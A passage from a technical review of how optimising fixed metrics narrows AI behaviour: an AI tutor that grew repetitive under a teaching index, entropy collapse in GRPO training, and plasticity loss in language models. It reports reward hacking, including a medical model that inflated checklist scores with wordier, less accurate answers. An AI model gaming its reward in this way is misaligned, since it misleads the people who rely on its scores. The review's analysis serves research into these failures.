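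The wording of the descriptions may well explain some of the fall in ratings. Of the 750 descriptions in the corrected plans, 748 were exact copies from the phrase bank. They were shorter than the originals and shared almost no words with the learner's story. The researchers put this text into the training plans, and it does not affect the index. It would be easy to separate the effect of the wording from that of the repetition by keeping the repetitive choices, writing new descriptions of them for each learner, and having educators rate the result. Until this is done, the fall of 1.43 points is an upper estimate of the harm done by repetition, at least for these 30 learners. All 30 were among the 589 used in training, so the ratings do not cover new cases.

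Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that a metric can be valid as a measure and still be unsafe to optimise, because people validate it on existing behaviour and optimisation produces behaviour that nobody has checked. They say their index would have done well on the checklist in Bean, Kearns and colleagues' *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks that examines whether they measure what they are supposed to. The index was certainly unsafe to optimise, but it is much less certain that it was valid beforehand. In the first round, the ratings had no significant relation to the index, and the 30 plans that scored lowest on it were rated as highly as the 8 that scored highest. However, 90% of the ratings were a 4 or a 5, which left little variation for any measure to predict, so the data can't show whether the index was valid.

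### One cognitive task for every learner

The tuned model repeated itself across the 200 unseen learners as well as within plans. It assigned all of them iterative practice as the cognitive task, whatever their knowledge, stage or setting, whereas the untuned model's most common choice had varied among all four options. On the other decisions, the tuned model still distinguished between learners but used only two or three options.

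The index does penalise this second kind of repetition, because practice suits some learners and not others. The cognitive-task score fell from 0.24 to 0.04, below the 0.135 that random choices would average over the 2,000 scenarios. Yet the overall index rose by 0.12, so the scores for the other four decisions must have risen by an average of 0.20 each. Those gains hid the loss from anyone who did not look at the five scores separately.

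The paper's abstract states that the model collapsed to the exact optimum of the index in every case. That can't be right for the unseen learners, since the optimum on the cognitive task is at least as high as the untuned model's 0.24. Under the published tables, the average index could reach roughly 0.65 if all combinations of conditions are equally common, well above 0.42. The tuned model learned to repeat an option, but often the wrong one for the learner. So the training removed variety that would have raised the index as well as variety that had no effect on it.

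The stories may partly explain this. The researchers asked both models to identify each learner's conditions and measured agreement with the correct labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Both models scored above 0.9 for the learner's prior knowledge. For the stage of learning, which helps determine the best cognitive task, Gemini scored 0.16 and Qwen 0.05. A simple word-counting classifier scored only 0.15, so the information was largely missing from the text. Across the five decisions, the easier the relevant conditions were to identify, the more options the tuned model kept using (a rank correlation of 0.95). This is suggestive at best, because there were only five data points and the analysis was planned after the main results.

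The choice of training cases may also have contributed. Most of the 30 targeted learners were novices at the skill-building stage, where no option is better than practice, whatever the goal. If the other training cases were similar, "practice" was a good guess throughout the training set.

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz recommend measuring adaptation by presenting a tutor with two learners who differ in one condition and scoring how much its decision changes. Zhang, Ross and colleagues use a related measure in *When Help is Unhelpful*. They replayed moments from real mathematics tutoring at which teachers had judged that the student needed either more help or more challenge. They measured how often an AI tutor challenged the student without helping too much at the moments that called for challenge. They also compared the tutor's mix of moves in the two kinds of moment using the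 Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when there is no difference. When the instructions spelled out what good tutoring required, Claude Opus 4.8 raised its share of suitable challenges from 21% to 83%, but its divergence stayed at about 0.18. It got better at challenging students but did not become noticeably more selective in its moves. The study did not train the model, so it is evidence about the measures and not about lock-in.

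### Attempts to keep the variety

To test whether a model could gain on the index without becoming repetitive, the researchers trained four more versions of Qwen, each on plans that corrected one decision and left the rest unchanged. On the 589 training cases, three versions scored 0.20, 0.24 and 0.25, compared with 0.185 for the untuned model and 0.40 for the repetitive one. The fourth, which had only 52 training examples, scored 0.10. The researchers infer from these results that, in practice, a model can achieve a high index only through repetition.

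The comparison doesn't support so strong a claim. Each version corrected only one of the five decisions, so even if repetition had no effect, one would expect at most about a fifth of the full gain. The best version achieved nearly a third. The training plans also had a repetition rate of about 0.60, close to the 0.59 average that one fully repeated decision and four at the original 0.49 would produce. This suggests that the corrected decision was repetitive in these plans too, and that variety survived only in the uncorrected decisions. The researchers have not released the plans in their training form, so outsiders can't check this. A fairer test would correct all five decisions while requiring the activities to differ.

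They also rescored the existing plans on the assumption that the learner makes progress. In the main version, the learner moves up one stage every two activities and counts as informed from the third activity onwards. Under these rules, repeating one set of choices is optimal for only 45 of the 432 combinations of conditions. The advantage of the corrected plans shrank from 0.37 to 0.07, and ranged from −0.02 to 0.15 under slower and faster progress. But the original plans that educators preferred still did not score higher, and changes in the new score tracked changes in ratings no better than changes in the old score had.

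So the simple repair removes the incentive to repeat but doesn't measure what the educators disliked. The rescored index still adds up separate activities and has no term for variety or coherence. Nobody trained a model on it, so it is unknown whether it would have produced better teaching.

### Where the training changed the model

The researchers used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additions to them. Between 75% and 93% of the change, measured by the sum of its squared entries, was in the output projection, the last step, which converts the model's internal state into scores for possible next words. The smallest addition they tried produced complete repetition, as did the larger ones. They interpret this as a shallow edit that changed what the model writes but did little to change how it processes the learner's situation.

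In the four versions that corrected one decision each, a smaller share of the change occurred in that last step, at 66% to 80% in three versions and 41% in the fourth. The researchers attribute the difference to these versions' training plans, which could not be reproduced by applying one habit in every context. Another explanation, which is hard to rule out, is that the repetitive version also had to memorise 100 stock phrases, and the last step could copy fixed text largely by itself. The researchers trained each version only once, so small differences between versions may be chance.

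### Other scores that add up separate parts

Scoring parts separately doesn't always produce repetition. Applying the same criteria to every activity favours repeating the best one, but a list of different criteria favours an answer that covers them all. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to answer medical questions by rewarding it for each item on a checklist. A panel of three strong AI judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the checklist, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but wordier and less accurate. About 90% of the checklist's weight rewarded the presence of something, so adding material was the way to score highly. Unlike Qwen, this model learned from scores, which makes it less likely that the gap between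 index and ratings in the tutor study arose only because Qwen copied examples. However, Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure variety.

Mildly optimising for such a score can also do some good. In *Evaluating and Improving Pedagogical Fit in LLM-Based AI Tutors*, Barlog, Craig and Peng (2026) averaged six scores for models' answers to programming students. They then asked the models to rewrite 62 weak answers once, using the scores as feedback. The average rose in 51 cases, and a course instructor judged 46 of the rewrites meaningful improvements. As with the cognitive task, the average hid losses. The score for teaching support rose from 0.07 to 0.35, but the scores for introducing concepts in the right order and for matching the intended level of thinking fell slightly.

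One alternative is to score the outcome of a whole lesson. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) rewards a tutor when a simulated student does better on a new problem after a conversation, provided the tutor makes no errors and doesn't hand over the solution. Reinforcement learning more than doubled how often the tutor asked for justification, although this wasn't part of the reward. But the tutor largely stopped withdrawing its support, for example by setting independent work, because the benefit comes after the conversation ends. According to a survey by Adak, Hazra and colleagues, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), step-by-step scores are easier to learn from but also easier to exploit, while delayed outcomes are closer to real learning but noisy and dependent on the simulated student.

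### What would happen under a new target

The tutor study found a loss of variety that did not show up in the index. It did not test responsiveness to correction, since nobody trained both the tuned and untuned Qwen on the same feedback from a revised index.

The result of such a test would probably depend on whether the feedback came as scores or as examples. The researchers sampled one plan from the tuned model for each of the 589 training cases, with some randomness in the sampling, and every plan was fully repetitive, so a reward for variety would have had nothing to reinforce. But LoRA leaves the original weights intact, so a developer can restore the untuned tutor at once by removing the added weights. That isn't possible when training overwrites a model's weights and nobody has kept a copy.

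## Language models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers

The AI tutor copied high-scoring plans and never tried its own. But when a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers often let a language model find high-scoring answers by trial and error. The program's marking rule is then the fixed metric. Entropy collapse is common in this kind of training, and one group of researchers has tested whether a model that has lost its variety also learns less from a new reward.

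### The training loop

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. One round has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each problem, sampling at random from its current policy.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training code subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. The difference is the answer's *advantage*. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25.
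4. An update raises the probability of every token in the answers with positive advantages, and lowers it for the answers with negative ones.

Generating answers takes a lot of computing, so developers usually make several updates from each batch. By the second update, the policy has moved away from the one that generated the answers. *Clipping* limits this drift. For each token, the code divides its probability under the current policy by its probability under the old one. Once this ratio passes 1.2 for a token with a positive advantage, or drops below 0.8 for a token with a negative one, the token stops affecting the update.

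### When entropy falls

The replicator rule from the three-option model also determines what happens to entropy. Write $A_i$ for option $i$'s advantage, its score minus the average. Then $dp_i/dt = p_i A_i$, and

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\sum_i \frac{dp_i}{dt}\log_2 p_i = -\sum_i p_i A_i \log_2 p_i = -\mathrm{Cov}(\log_2 p,\, A).$$

The first step works because the probabilities always sum to one, and the last because the average advantage is zero. Entropy falls when more likely outputs tend to earn higher rewards, and rises when less likely ones do. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply this result to language models in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, and *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) gives a similar short proof. For the ordinary policy gradient, $p_i A_i$ replaces $A_i$ in the covariance.

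Suppose a model has two approaches to a problem and uses the first 80% of the time. If only the first approach works, the average reward is 0.8 and the advantages are 0.2 and −0.8. The covariance is

$$0.8 \times 0.2 \times \log_2 0.8 \;+\; 0.2 \times (-0.8) \times \log_2 0.2 = 0.32.$$

An update of size 0.1 should therefore lower the entropy by 0.032 bits. The exact calculation gives the same fall, from 0.722 to 0.690 bits. If only the rarer approach works, the covariance is −0.32 and the entropy rises by about the same amount.

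A well-trained model already gives its right answers more probability than its wrong ones, so the covariance starts positive. Cui and colleagues found that it shrank during training but mostly stayed above zero, so entropy kept falling. The formula also implies that if a correction introduces a metric that rewards something the model rarely does, entropy should rise at first, unlike in ordinary training, and fall again only after that behaviour has become common.

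### How well the formula fits real training

Cui and colleagues report that the covariance matched the measured changes in entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues could not confirm this in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025). They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in five ways and recorded both quantities throughout, but the rank correlations between them were generally small. Yu, Li and Wu found a close fit in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026). Across 44 pairs of successive checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training), the formula correctly predicted the direction of the change in entropy 42 times. It accounted for 94% of the variation in the size of the change, with a median error of 13%.

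These results are less contradictory than they look because the two teams put different quantities into the formula. Yu and colleagues used the changes in the models' logits between checkpoints, while Jin and colleagues used the advantages, which can substitute for the logit changes only if training takes plain gradient steps. Nearly everyone uses the AdamW optimiser, which rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients, and Jin and colleagues suspect this explains the mismatch.

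When given the actual logit changes, the formula is little more than the first term of a Taylor expansion. It should fit whenever the steps are small, whatever caused them, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it seems. The formula explains well why a distribution narrowed, but it can't reliably predict the effect of the next update from the rewards alone.

### Does accuracy cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics or coding, without an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Entropy fell steeply at first and then slowly towards zero, while accuracy rose steeply and then levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. The first 800 accounted for 94% and 93%, so the remaining two-thirds of training changed either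 very little.

For each model and dataset, the two quantities followed a curve,

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $R$ is accuracy on held-out problems, $H$ is the average entropy per token (in natural units, not bits), and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve for one family of models, Qwen2.5, on the first 36 training steps. It predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. At zero entropy the curve gives $b - a$, which they interpret as a ceiling. On their account, the model pays for accuracy with entropy and stops improving when it has none left.

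The curve alone can't establish that account, because two quantities that both change fast and then level off will usually lie on some smooth curve even if neither depends on the other. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives an approximate version of the formula, but only for a particular schedule of learning rates and a target policy that is always right.

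Experiments that keep entropy from falling are more informative. Jin and colleagues used an adaptive bonus to keep it near its starting level, and accuracy still rose. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, accuracy reached 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for a model whose entropy had collapsed. Cui and colleagues found similar results with two methods of their own. *Clip-Cov* drops a few of the tokens with high covariance from each update, and *KL-Cov* penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), which documents their code in the training library verl, entropy was more than ten times as high with KL-Cov as with GRPO when GRPO's entropy levelled off. On seven mathematics tests, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 52.2% with KL-Cov and 45.8% with GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter model gained less, averaging 40.6% with KL-Cov and 38.6%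 with GRPO.

So the ceiling is specific to one training procedure and moves when the procedure changes. Cui and colleagues largely accept this, writing that the pattern may not be universal and that the ceiling is not an intrinsic limit of reinforcement learning.

Entropy also can't be used to tell which of several trained models is the most accurate. Of the six training methods Yu and colleagues compared, GTPO drove entropy almost to zero within a quarter of the run. Yet its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, compared with 71.8% for GRPO's.

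### One attempt or many

*Pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt at a problem is right, averaged over a set of problems. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ per attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Before training, a model might solve one problem on a two-problem test 50% of the time and the other 5% of the time. Its pass@1 would be 27.5%, and its pass@64 would be 98%, because 64 attempts would almost always include a right answer to each problem. If training changed the solve rates to 95% and 0.1%, pass@1 would rise to 47.6%, but pass@64 would fall to 53%.

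The training loop can easily produce this pattern. When the model makes eight attempts at the second problem, all eight are wrong 66% of the time, and the group then provides no training signal. The first problem keeps producing useful groups. Updates that improve the model on it can harm its performance on the second, because both answers depend on the same parameters.

The figures below come from Jin and colleagues. Each cell gives the average accuracy over 64 attempts (an estimate of pass@1), then pass@64, both in per cent. The last row is an instruction-following test that the model was not trained on.

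| Test | Original model | GRPO, one update per batch | GRPO, four updates per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 43.8 / 95.6 | 78.1 / 96.8 | 72.1 / 90.8 |
| Minerva (science and mathematics) | 14.4 / 60.3 | 34.6 / 64.3 | 31.1 / 55.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 60.0 | 28.8 / 63.3 | 31.4 / 63.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.8 / 33.3 | 14.7 / 50.0 | 14.9 / 56.7 |
| IF-Eval (instructions) | 22.7 / 80.5 | 30.2 / 72.9 | 29.8 / 70.4 |

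Pass@1 rose in every case. With four updates per batch, pass@64 fell on MATH500 and Minerva, as in the two-problem example, but rose on both AIME tests. With one update per batch, it rose on all four mathematics tests. The fall in pass@64 is therefore common but not inevitable, and depends on the training procedure as well as the reward.

### New solutions or old ones

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether this training teaches a model new solutions or only makes it produce its old ones more often. Yue and colleagues found that it mainly increases the frequency of reasoning the original model could already produce, and that it can reduce the number of problems the model solves when given many attempts. However, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, cite four studies in which trained models had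 abilities that the original models lacked. In their own experiments, they raised pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) by keeping entropy higher, and they conclude that narrowing is not an inherent limit of the method.

More recently, Yu and colleagues studied variety in solution strategies instead of final answers. They collected correct, soundly argued solutions from models before and after training and grouped them by core strategy. A model judged whether each argument was sound, and people audited the grouping. The effective number of strategies is $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the strategies in natural units. Every training method they could assess reduced this number, to between 84% and 99.9% of the original. For the 7-billion-parameter model that they trained with GRPO, it fell to 90%. That model's accuracy on MATH500, with one answer per problem and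 no randomness, rose from 36.0% to 71.8%, but its pass@64 fell from 94.8% to 93.0%, a difference of nine problems out of 500.

Models that kept more strategies also tended to have a higher pass@64, although this comparison covers only five or six methods at each model size, with one training run each. Losing a tenth of the strategies is far from a collapse. A model's strategies can change much less than its token entropy, which reflects every variation in wording.

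Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a new solution. A softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so in principle the original model could have produced any solution, given enough attempts. Training that raises a solution's probability from one in a million to one in two has found nothing new by that standard, but someone limited to 64 attempts would almost certainly not have seen the solution before. Counting right answers is also an imperfect test, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a model with 64 attempts can sometimes reach the right number by bad reasoning.

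For models of this size and training runs of this length, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mainly concentrates output on solutions the model could already produce. This isn't its only effect, because the rise on AIME 2025 from 33.3% to 56.7%, or seven more problems out of 30, is hard to dismiss as luck.

### Narrowing that does not come from the reward

A model can narrow even when there is no metric to optimise, so not every collapse can be blamed on a fixed metric. Park and colleagues studied training with random rewards, which carry no information about the answers. Their analysis shows that, to a first approximation, random rewards alone leave the expected entropy unchanged, but clipping changes it. The upper clipping limit, which applies to tokens with positive advantages, lowers entropy, and the lower limit, which applies to tokens with negative advantages, raises it.

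This is because clipping mostly affects rare tokens. If the upper limit is 1.2 times a token's old probability, a token at 1% stops gaining at about 1.2%, but a token at 90% can never reach the limit, which would be 108%. The upper limit therefore holds back rare tokens that scored well, and the lower limit restricts how far the probability of rare tokens that scored badly can fall. This depends on language models putting most of the probability on a few tokens, and Park and colleagues note that the directions of these effects could differ for other policies. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also finds that clipping lowers entropy under random rewards, and warns against treating a fall in entropy as a sign of progress.

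Reusing old answers strengthens the effect. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, final entropy was 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four, although the reward was identical. Less varied training problems also tended to lower entropy.

Rounding errors caused some collapses in entropy. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) traced one collapse to a default setting in common training software, which rounds the logarithm of each token's probability to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, before computing the ratio used in clipping. The errors are as likely to be positive as negative, but the software then exponentiates the difference between two rounded logarithms. Because the exponential curve bends upwards, the errors raise the ratio on average. Tokens therefore reach the upper clipping limit too early and the lower one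 too late, and both reduce entropy. The rounding changed how fewer than 0.1% of tokens were treated. When the researchers removed it and switched training to a more precise 16-bit format, entropy rose rapidly in a run that had previously collapsed.

Rounding doesn't explain every collapse. It matters only when the code clips, so it doesn't affect a method that makes a single update from each batch. Petrenko and colleagues point out that such a method can still lose entropy if the original model already favours the right answers. The starting model also matters. GRPO-like methods collapsed early with the newer Qwen3 models, while the single-update method held up better, but the pattern reversed with Qwen2.5-32B.

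### Methods of controlling entropy

The simplest remedy is *asymmetric clipping*. DAPO keeps the lower limit at 0.8 and raises the upper one from 1.2 to 1.28, so a rare token that does well can gain more probability from each batch. When Jin and colleagues made only this change, final entropy was 0.539 instead of 0.018. Lowering the lower limit has the opposite effect. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that entropy rose throughout training with the lower limit at 0.9, but fell rapidly towards zero at 0.8 or below.

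A fixed setting can't react if entropy starts to run away, so other methods adjust themselves during training. Petrenko and colleagues propose two that aim to keep entropy at its initial level:

- *ADAPO* changes DAPO's upper limit. After each round, it widens or narrows the margin above 1 by 5%, depending on whether entropy is below or above the target. The limit stays between 1.2 and 1.32.
- *REPO-R* changes the advantages. It multiplies a positive advantage by $1 - \zeta \ln p$ and a negative one by $1 + \zeta \ln p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. With $\zeta = 0.05$, a token at 1% gets 23% more credit in a right answer and 23% less blame in a wrong one, while a token at 90% is almost unaffected. The code doubles or halves $\zeta$ after each round, and can make it negative if entropy is too high.

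They tested these methods mainly on AppWorld, a benchmark with 90 training problems in which a model completes everyday tasks in simulated apps by writing Python code. The training reward is the share of automatic tests that the result passes, but the final evaluation counts a task as completed only if the result passes all of them. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on the normal and harder test sets, averaged over three runs, for Qwen3 models of two sizes. The entropy figure is the change in entropy from the original model to the best checkpoint. RLOO is the single-update method, and the entropy bonus is an adaptive version of the $\alpha H$ term.

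| Method | 8B: normal / hard | 8B: entropy | 32B: normal / hard | 32B: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46 / 21 | −64% | 67 / 46 | −57% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 48 / 26 | −6% | 71 / 49 | +27% |
| REPO-R | 49 / 25 | −9% | 73 / 54 | +7% |
| DAPO | 51 / 28 | +40% | 73 / 52 | +298% |
| ADAPO | 53 / 30 | −2% | 78 / 58 | +102% |
| RLOO | 53 / 32 | +4% | 77 / 61 | −36% |

GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy over the whole run, including the part after its best checkpoint. It also had the lowest scores in the table at both sizes. But the other methods' scores did not follow their entropy. RLOO lost more than a third of its entropy at the larger size and did about as well as ADAPO, whose entropy doubled. Petrenko and colleagues found that total entropy over training tracked accuracy better than final entropy did. Runs that differed in entropy only near the end had about the same accuracy.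 This makes sense if variety helps mainly while there is still something to discover.

On the AIME problems, preserving entropy helped little at 8 billion parameters and did some harm at 32 billion. At the larger size, the entropy of the model trained with DAPO rose more than sixfold, and the model solved 43% of the 2024 problems, compared with 51% for GRPO and 53% for RLOO. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that the original models had already been trained so heavily on such problems that little was left to explore.

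According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, accuracy falls under "entropy explosion" as well as under collapse, because an overly random policy rarely produces reasoning worth reinforcing. When Jin and colleagues removed every token with a positive advantage from the training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its final entropy was 2.18, compared with 0.04 under GRPO. Its average accuracy on mathematics was 17.1%, compared with 21.4% under GRPO.

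The methods also differ in how much memory and time they need. An exact entropy bonus needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position, which takes so much memory that Petrenko and colleagues had to use larger processors for their 32-billion-parameter runs. REPO-R needs only the probability of the token the model chose. RLOO performs very well but is slow, because the system has to finish each batch of answers before it can update the model, and finish the update before it starts the next batch. The other methods allow generation and updating to overlap.

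Jin and colleagues trained only on mathematics but also tested coding. Plain GRPO, with its collapsed entropy, raised average accuracy on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench from 3.6% to 12.4%. With the adaptive bonus that held entropy at its original level, accuracy reached only 6.3%. On mathematics, the bonus improved results by less than half a percentage point. It is unclear whether lower entropy caused the better coding, but anyone who judged the bonus only by its mathematics scores would have missed the weaker coding result.

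Covariance-based methods also have limits. In one Clip-Cov run reported by Yu and colleagues, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as answers grew until they hit the length limit. Nearly every answer was then wrong, so most groups provided no training signal and the model could not recover. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, similarly concludes that Clip-Cov slows collapse but doesn't prevent every kind. It also describes runs in which low entropy was productive, and recommends interpreting entropy together with accuracy on held-out problems.

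### Training on a second task

None of these experiments changed the reward partway through, so they can't show whether a narrowed model is harder to correct. Petrenko and colleagues tested this with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They trained it on mathematics, took the best checkpoint, and continued training on AppWorld. They also trained in the opposite order. Each sequence used GRPO, DAPO or REPO-R, with three runs each.

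In both orders, the models from GRPO did worse on the second task than those from DAPO and REPO-R. On AppWorld they lagged on both the normal and the harder test set. Petrenko and colleagues' explanation is that the GRPO models had lost their ability to explore, while the others began the second task with plenty of entropy and kept exploring. They plot the results of the second stage as learning curves, without a table of scores. The appendix does give average results for 8-billion-parameter models at their best checkpoints on each task, which show the state in which the models would have entered the second stage:

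| First task | Method | Score on the first task | Entropy compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024 / 2025) | GRPO | 45 / 32 | −47% |
| | DAPO | 43 / 32 | +158% |
| | REPO-R | 45 / 34 | +91% |
| AppWorld (normal / hard) | GRPO | 46 / 21 | −64% |
| | DAPO | 51 / 28 | +40% |
| | REPO-R | 49 / 25 | −9% |

On mathematics, the three methods scored almost the same but had very different entropy. Someone choosing a model by its AIME results would have had no reason to avoid the one trained with GRPO. This fits the condition that the metric does not reflect the loss of variety. The condition does not hold on AppWorld, where GRPO also scored lower.

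The experiment's weak point is that each model seems to have kept its own training method for the second task. A poor result for GRPO could then mean either that the first stage damaged the model or that GRPO is bad at teaching the second task. When AppWorld comes second, these explanations are hard to separate, because GRPO also does worst there when it starts from the original model. The opposite order gives clearer evidence, because GRPO learns the AIME problems as well as DAPO and REPO-R do when starting from the original model. If GRPO falls behind on AIME after training on AppWorld, the AppWorld stage is the more likely cause.

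The cause may not be the loss of entropy. The GRPO model also learned AppWorld less well, and its weights may have changed in ways that reduce plasticity, which is a separate problem. One test would be to train all three checkpoints and the original model with the same method in the second stage. Without the original model, the comparison can't show whether the first stage made any of them less responsive. Another test would be to raise the collapsed model's sampling temperature, a setting that spreads out its probabilities without changing what it has learned. If the model then learned the second task normally, low entropy would be the cause.

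Petrenko and colleagues also replaced the problems when they changed the reward. In the three-option model, the options stay the same and only their scores change, which is closer to what happens when people find a fault in a metric. Jin and colleagues found that training on mathematics lowered a model's entropy faster on mathematics prompts than on prompts from other fields. A model given a corrected reward for its old task would therefore start from the behaviour that had narrowed most, so Petrenko and colleagues' test may understate how slowly it would change.

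## Tests of whether trained language models can still learn

Petrenko and colleagues could not tell whether their GRPO models learned a second task poorly because they had stopped exploring or because their weights had changed. A language model can respond poorly to correction for at least three reasons, and each needs a different test:

- *Narrow sampling.* The policy rarely produces alternatives, so a new reward has little to reinforce, as in the three-option model.
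- *Slow weights.* The network changes little with each training step, even when it sees the right answer. This is loss of plasticity.
- *Unused feedback.* Somebody points out a mistake in conversation and the model's next answer doesn't fix it. No training takes place here, so the weights stay the same throughout.

Loss of plasticity also differs from forgetting. A model that learns French and then Japanese has forgotten if its French gets worse. It has lost plasticity if it now learns Vietnamese more slowly than it would have before. Testing plasticity therefore requires a new task, rather than the old tasks used to test forgetting. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, divide plasticity into two abilities that a network can lose separately: fitting new training data and doing well on unseen examples of the new task.

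### Vietnamese as a probe

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting the tables that convert tokens to numbers). Each model learned to predict the next token in English, then in Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, with 5 billion tokens per language. They ran up to 48 of these cycles, each with a new sample of text.

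After each cycle, the researchers copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, and then discarded the copy, so the main model never learned any Vietnamese. They chose Vietnamese because it belongs to a different family from the other eight languages, which should limit how much the earlier training helps. This probe supplies the correct text directly, so narrow sampling can't explain a poor result.

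During the probe, they measured the copy's prediction loss on held-out Vietnamese text every 95 steps. They then took the area under the curve (AUC) of loss against steps. Dividing this area by the number of steps gives the average loss during the probe, so a smaller area means faster learning. Suppose two copies both start at a loss of 7 and finish at 3. One falls steadily to 3 over the first tenth of the probe, and the other over the first fifth. Their average losses are 3.2 and 3.4, so the slower copy's area is about 6% larger, although their final losses are the same.

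The reported figure is the percentage change since the first cycle,

$$100\left(\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_k}{\mathrm{AUC}_1}-1\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of completed cycles. A positive figure means that the model learns Vietnamese less efficiently than it did after one cycle. The area also depends on the loss at the start of the probe, so it mixes the speed of learning with any head start.

Training on other languages helped the larger models at first, reducing the area by 0.5% for the 53-million-parameter model and by more than 1.5% for the largest. Eventually the area began to rise at every model size. The table shows when the rise began, with each block of 5 billion tokens in one language counted as a task.

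| Parameters (millions) | Task after which the area rose | Tokens by then (billions) | Task predicted by the power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 | 30 | 9 |
| 27 | 16 | 80 | 19 |
| 39 | 18 | 90 | 25 |
| 53 | 54 | 270 | 32 |
| 83 | 54 | 270 | 46 |
| 106 | 62 | 310 | 56 |
| 314 | 118 | 590 | 138 |

The last column uses the curve that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted to these data,

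$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83},$$

where $T$ is the task and $P$ the number of parameters. (The fitted exponent is 0.8269.) Doubling a model's size delays the onset by about 77%, so larger models hold out longer in total but for fewer tokens per parameter. The curve predicts an onset after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters, and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. These are long extrapolations from a fit that misses the 53-million-parameter model by 22 tasks.

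*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) gives them some outside support. As Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues summarise it, models with a billion parameters did worse after fine-tuning if their original training had gone beyond 2 trillion tokens, but models with 7 billion parameters showed no consistent sign of this. The study measured performance after fine-tuning, not the speed of learning, so the agreement may be partly coincidence.

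The effect is also small. Onset is the point where extra training stops helping, but the model can remain better than it was after the first cycle for a long time afterwards. The 27-million-parameter model reached onset at 80 billion tokens but did not fall back to its first-cycle result until 320 billion. The last language before the probe can affect the result as much as the whole trend does. For the smallest model, the area was 1.7% larger after Russian than after English. The researchers therefore located the onset by probing only after Chinese, German and Russian, which help with Vietnamese to a similar degree, and averaging neighbouring results.

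Repeatedly switching languages could itself have caused the damage, so the three smallest models were also trained on an unchanging mixture of all eight languages. The area eventually rose in all three, again later in the larger ones. The 27-million-parameter model returned to its first result after 475 billion tokens. That looks slower than under switching, but the baselines are not equivalent because the first probe came after 5 billion tokens in this experiment and after 40 billion in the switching experiment. The experiment still shows that plasticity loss can occur without abrupt changes.

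Liu and Mou moved networks from one task to the next in small steps, for example by slowly raising the share of training data from the new task. They found that the networks lost much less of their ability to learn than after a sudden switch. The tasks used images and artificial text, with no rewards. If the result carries over to language models trained with rewards, a developer who replaces a faulty metric may do better to phase in the new one.

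### What slows the weights

One likely cause is that weights grow during training. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which make the output depend mainly on the relative sizes of the weights. If every weight doubles, the output hardly changes, but a training step of the same size is now half as large relative to the weights. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) express this as an effective learning rate, which for common optimisers such as Adam is $\eta/\lVert\theta\rVert$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate the developer sets and $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the overall size of the weights. They found that raising the effective rate again helped networks replace old features with new ones, including in reinforcement learning. The increase has to be temporary, because large steps prevent the fine adjustments that good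 performance needs.

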